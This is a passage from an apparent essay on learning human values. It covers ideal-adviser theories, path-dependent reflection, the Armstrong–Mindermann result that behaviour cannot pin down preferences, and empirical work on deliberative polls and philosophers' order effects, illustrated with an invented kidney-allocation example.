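The philosopher David Enoch turns this into a general objection, which Sobel presents in order to answer it. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in the watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if things are good for a person because she desires them, there is no independent fact that better-informed desires could reflect more accurately. Enoch concludes that people who hold this view of value have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones.

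Sobel replies that information lets the person respond to the option as it really is. He compares this to finding someone's favourite ice cream flavour. A careful tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. These precautions make sense even though only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite, and the tester can take them without knowing which one she will like best.

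Sobel's reply works well for ice cream and for Ana's belief about weight. It also gives her a reason to find out what waiting five years for a kidney is like. It gives less support to the last change in her year, when she stops giving B credit for having children. When she chose B, she already understood that B had three children. She changed her mind because of an argument about fairness, and her earlier and later selves would disagree about whether the change corrected an error.

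### Is there a fact about what she would think?

People often make and check claims about what someone would think. For example, Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was, and anyone can confirm this by opening the boxes. A claim about Ana's year could be true in the same way once someone has specified the reflection procedure, though it may have to be a claim about probability. If she would decide to draw lots in seven out of ten versions of the year, "she has a 70% chance of deciding to draw lots" is more accurate than "she would draw lots."

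The problem is greater for advisers who know everything. Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that there is no bird's-eye view from which we would know what each of our possible lives would be like, though many people share this ideal. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing a life. Someone who chooses liquorice ice cream over peach keeps the same tastes, so she can compare the two. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and she could fully appreciate either life only by being the sort of person who leads it. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

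Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had reached a similar conclusion the year before, calling the approach unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarises part of his argument. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may leave a person unable to experience the next without bias. The adviser would therefore need to live them one after another, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and remembering thousands might drive her mad. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related point that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things.

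There are two good replies. Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that the all-knowing adviser is puzzling, not that it is impossible, and that her objections don't affect accounts that require only as much information as the person can take in. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of the person, each with a different history, would vote and trade, so nobody would need amnesia. None of them would have lived every life, but the article argues that this matters less than it seems, because a method for finding out roughly what a person values can tolerate some error, while ideal-adviser theories define what is good for her and so have to be right in every case.

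So the claim still holds for Ana if her process of reflection is one a human being could go through, such as spending a year reading and talking to surgeons. The more idealized the process becomes, the harder it is to be sure that the person going through it would still be Ana, or that there is a single answer to what she would think.

### The same two arguments in a different order

Suppose Ana's procedure includes two essays. One argues that a death harms everyone who depended on the person who died, so hospitals should count a patient's children. The other argues that every patient has an equal claim to live, however much other people need them. Ana has already stopped counting patients' weight, drinking and past crimes, so children are the only remaining factor that could decide between A and B.

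If she reads the essay on dependents first, she accepts that everyone a death affects should count. She then agrees with much of the essay on equal claims, but takes it to mean that each affected person should count equally, including B's three children, so she still chooses B. If she reads the essay on equal claims first, she concludes that the needs of others have no place in the decision. She then sees the essay on dependents as a sympathetic statement of a mistake, so she draws lots.

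An invented model shows how both views could be stable. Ana's position is a number from −1 (equal claims) to +1 (children count), and she starts undecided at 0. An essay moves her 60% of the way to the end of the scale it supports if she already leans that way or is undecided, but only 10% of the way if she leans the other way.

| | Dependents first | Equal claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0 | 0 |
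| After one essay | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| After both essays | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| After reading both again in the same order | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| After many rounds | +0.69 | −0.69 |

Rereading the essays doesn't make the two versions of Ana agree. Both have read the same words, thought for equally long, made their views consistent, and would endorse those views if asked, so all four meanings of "considered" apply to both. But their views are not completely stable. If the Ana at +0.44 reread only the essay on equal claims, her score would fall below zero on the fourth rereading.

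Reflection is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order in which a person considers the material, as well as on the material itself. This threatens the claim that arbitrary details don't matter, because the order in which someone reads two essays could change their view on who should get a kidney, even though that order seems irrelevant to the question. Carlsmith argues that ordinary life shapes values in this way, through whom people happen to meet and what they then read, and that more idealised reflection might do the same.

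The way facts are presented is another such detail. In 1988 David Velleman objected to Brandt's account, arguing that the same facts can be presented in many ways, with different effects on what people want, and that no one way is ideally vivid. Loeb (1995) also argues that a person's informed desires depend on how she gets the information. Ana could learn about kidney failure from a table of survival rates or from a film about one family, and both could be accurate.

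Someone who updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, so path dependence is not inevitable. Order mattered to Ana because each essay's force depended on what she had already accepted. If a question has an independent answer, we could call that a bias and correct it. Sobel's ice-cream tester can vary the order because each spoonful does little to change what the taster likes. But the essays change the person whose view we are trying to measure. Varying their order would produce two versions of Ana with different views, and averaging those views would give a position that neither version holds.

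The usual reply is that different routes may still lead to the same view if reflection goes on long enough. Smith expected fully rational people to converge, and Carlsmith allows that they might. My example of Ana doesn't rule this out, since I invented the percentages and different ones would bring her two versions together. But an AI that relies on convergence needs evidence of it, and one person's long reflection doesn't provide any, even if her view is settled by the end.

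### Whether the answer binds her now

Even if every route led to drawing lots, Ana could ask why that should matter today, when she wants B to have the kidney. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal adviser's wishes may not. Norlin explains that an adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless person's remarks hurt her friends. If the tactless person lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self craves it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the same intuition, that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

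Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what already motivates her. If Ana wants to be fairer than she is, she has her own reason to listen to a fairer version of herself. This reply works only if she has such an ideal. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds another limit by arguing that an informed self can reasonably want her to want only what it could explain to her. On this account, an adviser's conclusion carries no weight with Ana if nobody could lead her to it by reasons she can follow.

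Carlsmith imagines an extreme case, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to anyone with a human brain, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. But he would also become an egoist if he read a persuasive enough novel, and knowing that doesn't make him an egoist or settle whether he should read it. He concludes that hypothetical selves are possible advisers, and that the actual person has to decide which of them to heed.

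Yudkowsky is similarly cautious about people extrapolating what others would want. He thinks that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that answer, because people are too ready to interfere with someone for that person's own good. He thinks a superintelligent AI needs different precautions, because without them it might grant a wish that kills the person who wished for it.

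The claim that considered views have authority is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that what Ana would think after good reflection is evidence about what she should think now. That evidence is better when she already accepts the standards that led to the new view and could follow the steps. Correcting her mistake about weight easily meets both conditions. Drawing lots meets them if she cares about fairness and finds the argument convincing when she hears it. If she hears it and still wants B to have the kidney, a prediction that another eleven months would change her mind is a weak reason to overrule her.

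### When reflection could lead to different answers

One response to path dependence is to act only where the paths agree. Both versions of Ana ignore weight, so a model could safely ignore it too. Neither would simply give the kidney to A, so the model could rule that out. But one would give it to B and the other would draw lots, and they disagree about whether the children are a good reason.

Yudkowsky's proposal includes a version of this. Where the future is unpredictable, his AI would leave options open, and it would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

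Agreement among all the paths becomes less likely as their number grows. If each of ten paths independently has a 90% chance of leading to Ana's most common answer, all ten will do so only 35% of the time, and at least nine will 74% of the time. Someone has to choose the threshold and which paths to include, since including a path in which Ana joins a cult could prevent agreement on almost anything. Leaving a question open is also harmful when a kidney is waiting. Arbital describes a similar problem with someone whose preferences between pizza toppings are circular. A helper could work out what she would ask for once she understood the circle, but if her answer varied wildly with how it was explained, the helper should do something simpler, such as letting her choose the topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

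A second response is to let Ana choose the procedure. She could ask to read the essays several times in alternating order, or to hear from surgeons but not from campaigners. Her choice makes the result hers in a way it wouldn't be if engineers had designed the procedure. Yudkowsky includes this idea when he writes that volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

Carlsmith raises several difficulties. Ana may be as torn about procedures as she is about patients. Her choice of procedure is also only another current view, so it is unclear why it should overrule the rest. If the procedure she picks would make her give up something she treasures, she might reasonably decide that the procedure is wrong. Some people would choose never to hear from anyone who disagrees with them. Appealing to what they would choose if they were better informed requires a procedure for informing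 them, and choosing that procedure raises the same difficulties. Checking that Ana would approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much, because she would also approve of successful brainwashing.

The third response is to keep the reflection so short that the path it takes hardly affects the conclusion. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposes asking what he calls one-step hypotheticals. The AI estimates what Ana would judge at the moment a friend's question or an email made her think about something she hadn't considered. It does this for many possible prompts, treating each as the first of its kind that she meets within a short period, such as a week. One of Armstrong's examples is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Few people have a view on this, but most could form one without becoming a different sort of person. The method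 gives the AI little room to shape the values it is supposed to learn, and Armstrong describes it as a minimal first step towards extrapolated volition.

In Ana's case, the AI would consider each essay as the first one she reads. It would estimate that she leans towards counting children after one and towards equal claims after the other, at +0.60 and −0.60 in the invented model. The order of the essays no longer decides which view remains, but the AI now has to reconcile two conflicting judgments. Armstrong expects such conflicts to be common and the answers to depend partly on phrasing, but he still thinks the answers contain a great deal of information.

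In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he suggests reconciling them by combining people's momentary judgments in a way that respects their preferences about their own preferences. Even a judgment that those preferences would overrule would keep a small weight, because once a system starts discarding judgments, it is hard to say where it will stop. His critic in that exchange worries instead that people's momentary judgments can rest on bad information and confused philosophy, and that an AI that relied on them could carry those faults into everything it did.

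Ana's scores from the first section show what short steps can miss. An email might persuade her to stop counting any one of the four features on which A and B differ:

| What she stops counting | A's lead over B | Chance that she picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.3 | 43% |
| Weight | +0.1 | 52% |
| Drinks | −0.6 | 35% |
| Past crimes | −1.3 | 21% |
| Children | +0.9 | 71% |
| All four | 0 | 50% |

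No single step makes her indifferent between the patients. A model could add up the four changes and get zero, but only by assuming that each would have the same effect regardless of what else she had already accepted. The two essays show how that assumption can fail. But shorter hypotheticals are easier to test, because a researcher can send Ana the email and ask her what she thinks.

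## Telling a mistake from a preference

Even if a model could predict every choice Ana will make, including her response to any email she might receive, we might still not know what she wants. Some of her choices may be mistakes, and a complete list of her choices doesn't show which ones.

Imagine that the screens now show the patients' ages as well. Ana says that age shouldn't matter. She then judges 20 pairs in which the patients differ only in age, so both would gain the same number of years from the kidney, and she picks the younger patient every time. At least three explanations fit:

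- Youth: Ana wants younger patients to come first and chooses accordingly. She denies it because the denial sounds fairer, or because she has never noticed.
- Years: Ana wants the kidney to add as many years of life as possible. She guesses those years from the patient's age and overlooks the figure on the screen.
- Equal chances: Ana wants every patient to have the same chance, but she feels more sympathy for younger people and clicks on them before she has thought about it.

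Now an assistant has to decide on Ana's behalf between a 30-year-old who would gain eight years and a 60-year-old who would gain twelve.

| Explanation | What Ana would do | What the assistant should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Pick the 30-year-old | Pick the 30-year-old |
| Years | Pick the 30-year-old | Pick the 60-year-old |
| Equal chances | Pick the 30-year-old | Draw lots |

Using this pair as a held-out question wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same answer. Someone could point to the figures on the screen and see whether Ana changes her mind, as the years explanation suggests. But if she did, a defender of the youth explanation could add that she changes her answer when a question embarrasses her, and both explanations would fit again.

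### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such repairs are always possible. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person in two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The result is a policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation:

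p(R) = π

They assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The policy covers speech too, so Ana's statement that age shouldn't matter is one more piece of behaviour to explain.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

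This ignorance can lead an AI to choose badly. Suppose Ana's reward is +1 for giving the kidney to one patient and −1 for the other, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong patient, it gets two points less than it could have, a shortfall known as regret. Drawing lots gives an expected regret of one point either way, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. Whatever an AI does, there is a possible reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

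### Why simplicity doesn't single out the right explanation

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this rule, Occam's razor, would help here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three pairs that fit anyone's behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants. For the choice between the 30-year-old and the 60-year-old, these would be:

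| Pair | Reward for picking the 30-year-old | Reward for picking the 60-year-old | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Both signs reversed | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| No reward at all | 0 | 0 | Follows the policy regardless |

All three planners pick the 30-year-old. If the top row were right, Ana would never make a mistake, and the assistant should copy her. If the middle row were right, she would get everything wrong, and the assistant should avoid whatever she would do. If the bottom row were right, she would want nothing, and it wouldn't matter to her what the assistant did.

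The proof that these pairs are simple has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits Ana's behaviour already contains her policy, because running its planner on its reward function produces that policy. Extracting the policy takes only a short extra instruction.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three useless pairs. For example, "give one point to whatever the policy would do" defines the reward function in the top row.
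3. So each useless pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.

A separate argument shows that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour can't reliably distinguish what they want from its opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward in the correct pair and have the planner reverse the signs back before it acts. Ana's behaviour stays the same, and the program is about as long as before. But an AI that relied on the new reward function would work against everything she wants.

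Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the useless ones, but the theorem doesn't show this. They give three main reasons for the conjecture. First, a realistic account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to include the size of the effect in each case. Second, people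 disagree about what counts as irrational, so any particular account involves choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Third, nobody has found a simple way to calculate a person's goals from her behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

These reasons make it likely that the correct pair is complex, but a person's whole policy is complex too. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour works by representing what she wants and how she goes about getting it. A search for the shortest program would then find the correct pair first, because the useless pairs would have to contain that program and so would be slightly longer. Even a slight difference could matter, since under a standard simplicity rule each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, and 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But which explanation needs the extra bits can depend on the programming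 language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have only an intuitive standard for which languages are reasonable. The theorem therefore shows that we can't count on simplicity to find what Ana wants, though it might still do so.

It also doesn't rule out evidence from inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens. Bob bets very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Her action is the same either way. If Alice were a computer program, we could read its code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. With a human brain, we would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

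We can still learn what people want from what they do, despite the theorem, but we need a normative assumption about which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. The behaviour alone can't tell us that. The Bradley-Terry model already contains such an assumption, because it treats errors as random and as rarer when one option is much better. If Ana picks the younger patient 20 times out of 20, the model will give youth a large weight, which treats her choices as a preference for younger patients even if she sincerely denies having one.

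### Unlimited data and the problem of doing better

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and says it remains wide open.

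The table would be enough if the assistant only had to choose as Ana would. To improve on her choices, it has to know which ones to discard, and a more accurate table wouldn't show that. Engineers normally improve a model by comparing its predictions with what people do, but this also rewards the model for reproducing Ana's mistakes. Christiano concludes that the model of a person's errors "isn't an afterthought".

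He concedes that simple assumptions about errors work in narrow domains. An AI can learn from drivers how to get somewhere, because they want roughly the same thing and their mistakes are fairly obvious. He doubts that the method would work for designing a city. Choosing between kidney patients is narrow in that it involves only a few features and two options, but it isn't easy in the way driving is, because people don't agree on what a good choice would be.

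Christiano also suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question is badly defined rather than answer it. If Ana's choices come from several competing processes, her goals might not be contained in any single part of her brain. Someone would then have to decide which processes the assistant should serve, and theories of what counts as a corrected view differ on that.

### What recent theory can recover

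Most recent mathematical results assume a particular way that people turn preferences into choices, then work out what can be learned about their preferences from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Suppose an observer assumes only that her choices improve until, on average, she does almost as well as if she had always chosen the best option. The observer can then learn to pick what suits her best, but can't reliably learn how much better it is than the alternatives.

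The observer can learn more by assuming that her estimates of what she likes become accurate and that she follows the Boltzmann rule. This rule extends the Bradley-Terry formula to any number of options. How often she picks a worse option then shows how much worse it is, but only if the observer knows β, which measures how consistently she picks the better option. If she picks one of two films 73% of the time, the gap between them is one point when β is 1 and half a point when β is 2, and the observer can't tell which is right from the 73% alone.

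*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that rewards learned from someone who behaves nearly as assumed can carry over to new situations. But the method also needs some randomness in people's behaviour to identify their rewards, so it excludes people who always make the same choice. It could not identify Ana's rewards from her 20 identical choices.

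Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a standard example, in which adding a bonus for being in a situation and subtracting its expected value from the step that led there changes the reward function but not the behaviour. The observer therefore can't detect the change with any amount of data. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that observing someone in sufficiently varied environments can produce rewards that work in new ones, even if the rewards aren't fully identified.

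None of this helps if the assumed planner is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the calculation still gives a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also reveals only part of an agent's model of the world. Ana's 20 choices, for example, don't show whether she thinks younger patients gain more years, so an AI that had seen only those choices might not predict what she would do once someone corrected her.

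### Asking people what they regret

An obvious way to identify a mistake is to ask the person. Suppose Ana hears that the 60-year-old would have gained four more years. If she says she would take her choice back, that supports the years explanation. If she says she should have tossed a coin, that supports the equal-chances explanation. If she stands by her choice, that supports the youth explanation.

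The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable her regrets are. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and her response has an 80% chance of matching the true one and a 10% chance of matching each of the others. If she takes back her choice in favour of the 60-year-old, the probability of the years explanation rises from 33% to 80%. If her response matched the true explanation only a third of the time, that probability would stay at 33%.

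We can't get the 80% from Ana's behaviour. A researcher could measure how often her description of her choices matches the choices themselves, but can't check her regrets against a separate record of what she wants, because none exists. She might regret picking the younger patient only because someone was watching. Trusting her regrets is therefore a normative assumption, though a modest one. If her regrets are right even slightly more often than chance, and her errors are independent, several hundred regrets would let us reject the idea that she wants the opposite of everything she does.

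Regrets can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An AI that relied on regrets would have to decide whether to use those from before or after the argument.

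### What people agree is a mistake

People identify one another's mistakes all the time. Almost anyone who sees a man put salt in his coffee, take a sip and grimace will conclude that he wanted sugar. The theorem may therefore seem to have no practical importance.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. People often agree about who has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. An AI could use those assumptions to rule out the three useless pairs, since nobody thinks that the man hates everything he tries to get.

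But the shared assumptions don't cover every case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In Ana's case, most people would agree that overlooking a figure on the screen is a mistake, but they would disagree about her sympathy for the young. Some would call it a prejudice, while others think that someone who has lived fewer years has a stronger claim to more. The shared assumptions can therefore help to test the years explanation, but they can't settle the choice between youth and equal chances.

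*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests studying mistakes more directly by collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known. For example, a researcher could ask Ana to pick whichever patient would gain the most years. If she still picks the 30-year-old in the new case, she must be misreading or ignoring the figures, because the researcher has set the goal. A model could learn her typical errors this way and allow for them when she pursues her own goals. This assumes that she makes the same errors under both kinds of goal, which is plausible for misreading a table but less so for sympathy, since an explicit goal might stop her from acting on it.

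### Assumptions learned from text

Language models may already have learned the assumptions people share, because their training text is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising one another's choices. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, since the models would be using other people's judgments as well as Ana's behaviour.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by using a language model to estimate the probability that a bias affected each choice in a set of training data. The higher the probability, the lower the β that the reward model uses for that choice, so the choice has less influence on the scores. In one of the paper's examples, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and concerned with social justice. Most think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement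 than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because the first group is part of the second.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. They simulated careless annotators by labeling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On one collection of about 29,000 cases, a model trained in the ordinary way gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time. A model trained with less weight on suspicious choices gave it 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model not trained on these labels.

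The method's success depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. GPT-5.2 identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs in the smaller collection. Mistral-7B, an older and much smaller model, reached 82% on the larger one, but only after a correction. It had tended to pick the wrong answer as the more biased one for some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where this happened and reverse the model's verdicts. This is a practical version of the reversed-sign problem, and solving it required labelled examples. GPT-5.2 didn't need the correction, which suggests that stronger models have learned more of the shared assumptions.

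In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone would take the larger amount, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better. Yet every GPT-4o response the researchers reviewed drew that conclusion, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. The equivalent error in Ana's case would be to infer that she values youth from pairs in which the younger patient also gains more years.

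In another of their experiments, the models read research summaries that described loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as a bias. GPT-4o gave losses about 9% more weight than gains without a summary, and 79% more after reading one that reported strong loss aversion in people. Labelling something a bias evidently doesn't prevent a model from copying it. But the prompt told the models to use only the information in the summary, which may have encouraged copying, and both models are now old.

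Even a model that made none of these errors would have a further limitation. Horter and colleagues could measure accuracy because their questions had correct or least biased answers. Nobody could write such an answer for Ana's preference for younger patients without first deciding whether that preference is a bias. A language model would probably give a confident verdict anyway, based on what people have written about age and fairness, but that verdict would reflect how other people judge such choices and not necessarily what Ana wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI reinterprets people's choices, and they defend reinterpretation only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Sympathy for the young doesn't meet that condition, so an assistant following their rule would have no grounds for treating Ana's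 choices as mistakes unless she said they were.

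## Can considered views be predicted from quick ones?

Ana might come to see her preference for younger patients as a mistake if she thought about it for longer. She can't spend a year on every question, so it would help if an AI could predict from her quick answers what she would conclude after that much thought. The AI would need to know how people's views change as they deliberate, and someone would have to check its predictions against what people actually conclude.

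### A weekend of argument

A deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, measures how opinions change when people learn about an issue and discuss it. The organisers survey a representative sample of the public. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and can question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they take the survey again, in private, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polling as a standard for judging how AI systems influence people's views, since many people consider it a beneficial way to change minds.

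*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, 523 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

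Some views changed much more than others. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for DACA, which protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. But on a proposal to tax capital gains like wages, neither party's average rating changed by more than 0.2 points. The control group's answers on all these issues changed very little.

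Some people changed their minds even though they started with a strong opinion. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it 6.5 on average after the weekend, though someone at the top of a scale can only move down. Discussion also seems to matter more than information. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so a model that predicted how Ana would react to a set of facts could miss most of the change in her views.

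In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) returned to the same people ten months later. They combined the 26 proposals that had most divided the parties into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
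| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On every issue except health care, the average view after ten months was closer to the starting average than to the average on the Sunday. Compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

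A year after the weekend, however, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, against 4 points in the control group. Some of that gap may have existed before the weekend, because participants' policy scores were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, a bigger difference than the weekend made to the overall score. But when Fishkin and colleagues predicted people's votes from their characteristics before the weekend, they still underestimated support for Biden among participants with moderately liberal scores. They think the weekend made participants more politically engaged.

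If Ana had been in Dallas, it wouldn't be obvious which of her later answers was her considered view. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't matter for a public consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual news and friends. That is a good reason to prefer the Sunday answer, but someone could say that a view that doesn't last through ten months of ordinary life was never settled. A reflection procedure therefore has to specify both how long people deliberate and when to ask them.

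### Who moves, and in which direction

A model that predicted every average in that table could still be wrong about Ana, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured how much deliberation changes people's positions relative to one another. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of participants. Leaving ties aside, it is:

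τ = (pairs still in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If their ratings become 3, 6 and 9, every rating has changed but the order is the same, so τ is 1. If the ratings become 8, 5 and 2, the average and the spread haven't changed, but the order of every pair has reversed, so τ is −1.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two online deliberative polls, one on rules for virtual worlds (6,342 people) and one on rules for generative AI (1,529 people). People were randomly assigned to deliberate or to join a control group that only answered the two surveys. τ was lower among the people who deliberated on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Ordinary inconsistency also lowers τ, but it should have affected the control groups too. So deliberation changes people's positions relative to one another, which a model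 that moved everyone towards the average informed opinion would miss.

Part of the reshuffling may depend on who else is in the group. In a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, especially when speakers gave reasons. New information made no comparable difference. The pattern also held, more weakly, for participants who said nothing on the topic. These are correlations. The researchers adjusted for people's starting opinions, but a group that was already about to change its mind might also voice more support. If the other speakers do influence the result, complete knowledge of Ana wouldn't be enough to predict her view after a weekend of discussion. A model could at best give a probability based on the groups she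 might join.

### People who have already thought about it for years

Many professional philosophers have spent years on moral questions. If long reflection makes judgments less dependent on arbitrary details, the order in which cases are presented should affect philosophers less than other people.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker wearing a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. A third case replaced the push with a trapdoor. Each participant rated the switch case and one of the other two, from 1 (extremely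 good) to 7 (extremely bad).

On average, participants rated the switch case 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They gave the switch and push cases the same rating 24% of the time if they saw the switch first, and 45% of the time if they saw the push first. The order effect was about as large for philosophers as for other participants. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, or who said they already had a stable opinion about such cases, were no less affected, though these groups were smaller and the study could have missed a modest difference.

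The wording of a question had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a policy that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the options described how many would die, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case against 49. Order and wording affected their answers no less, but the extra thought changed how they rated the cases. Of those who reflected, 39% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. According to Daily Nous'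 *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

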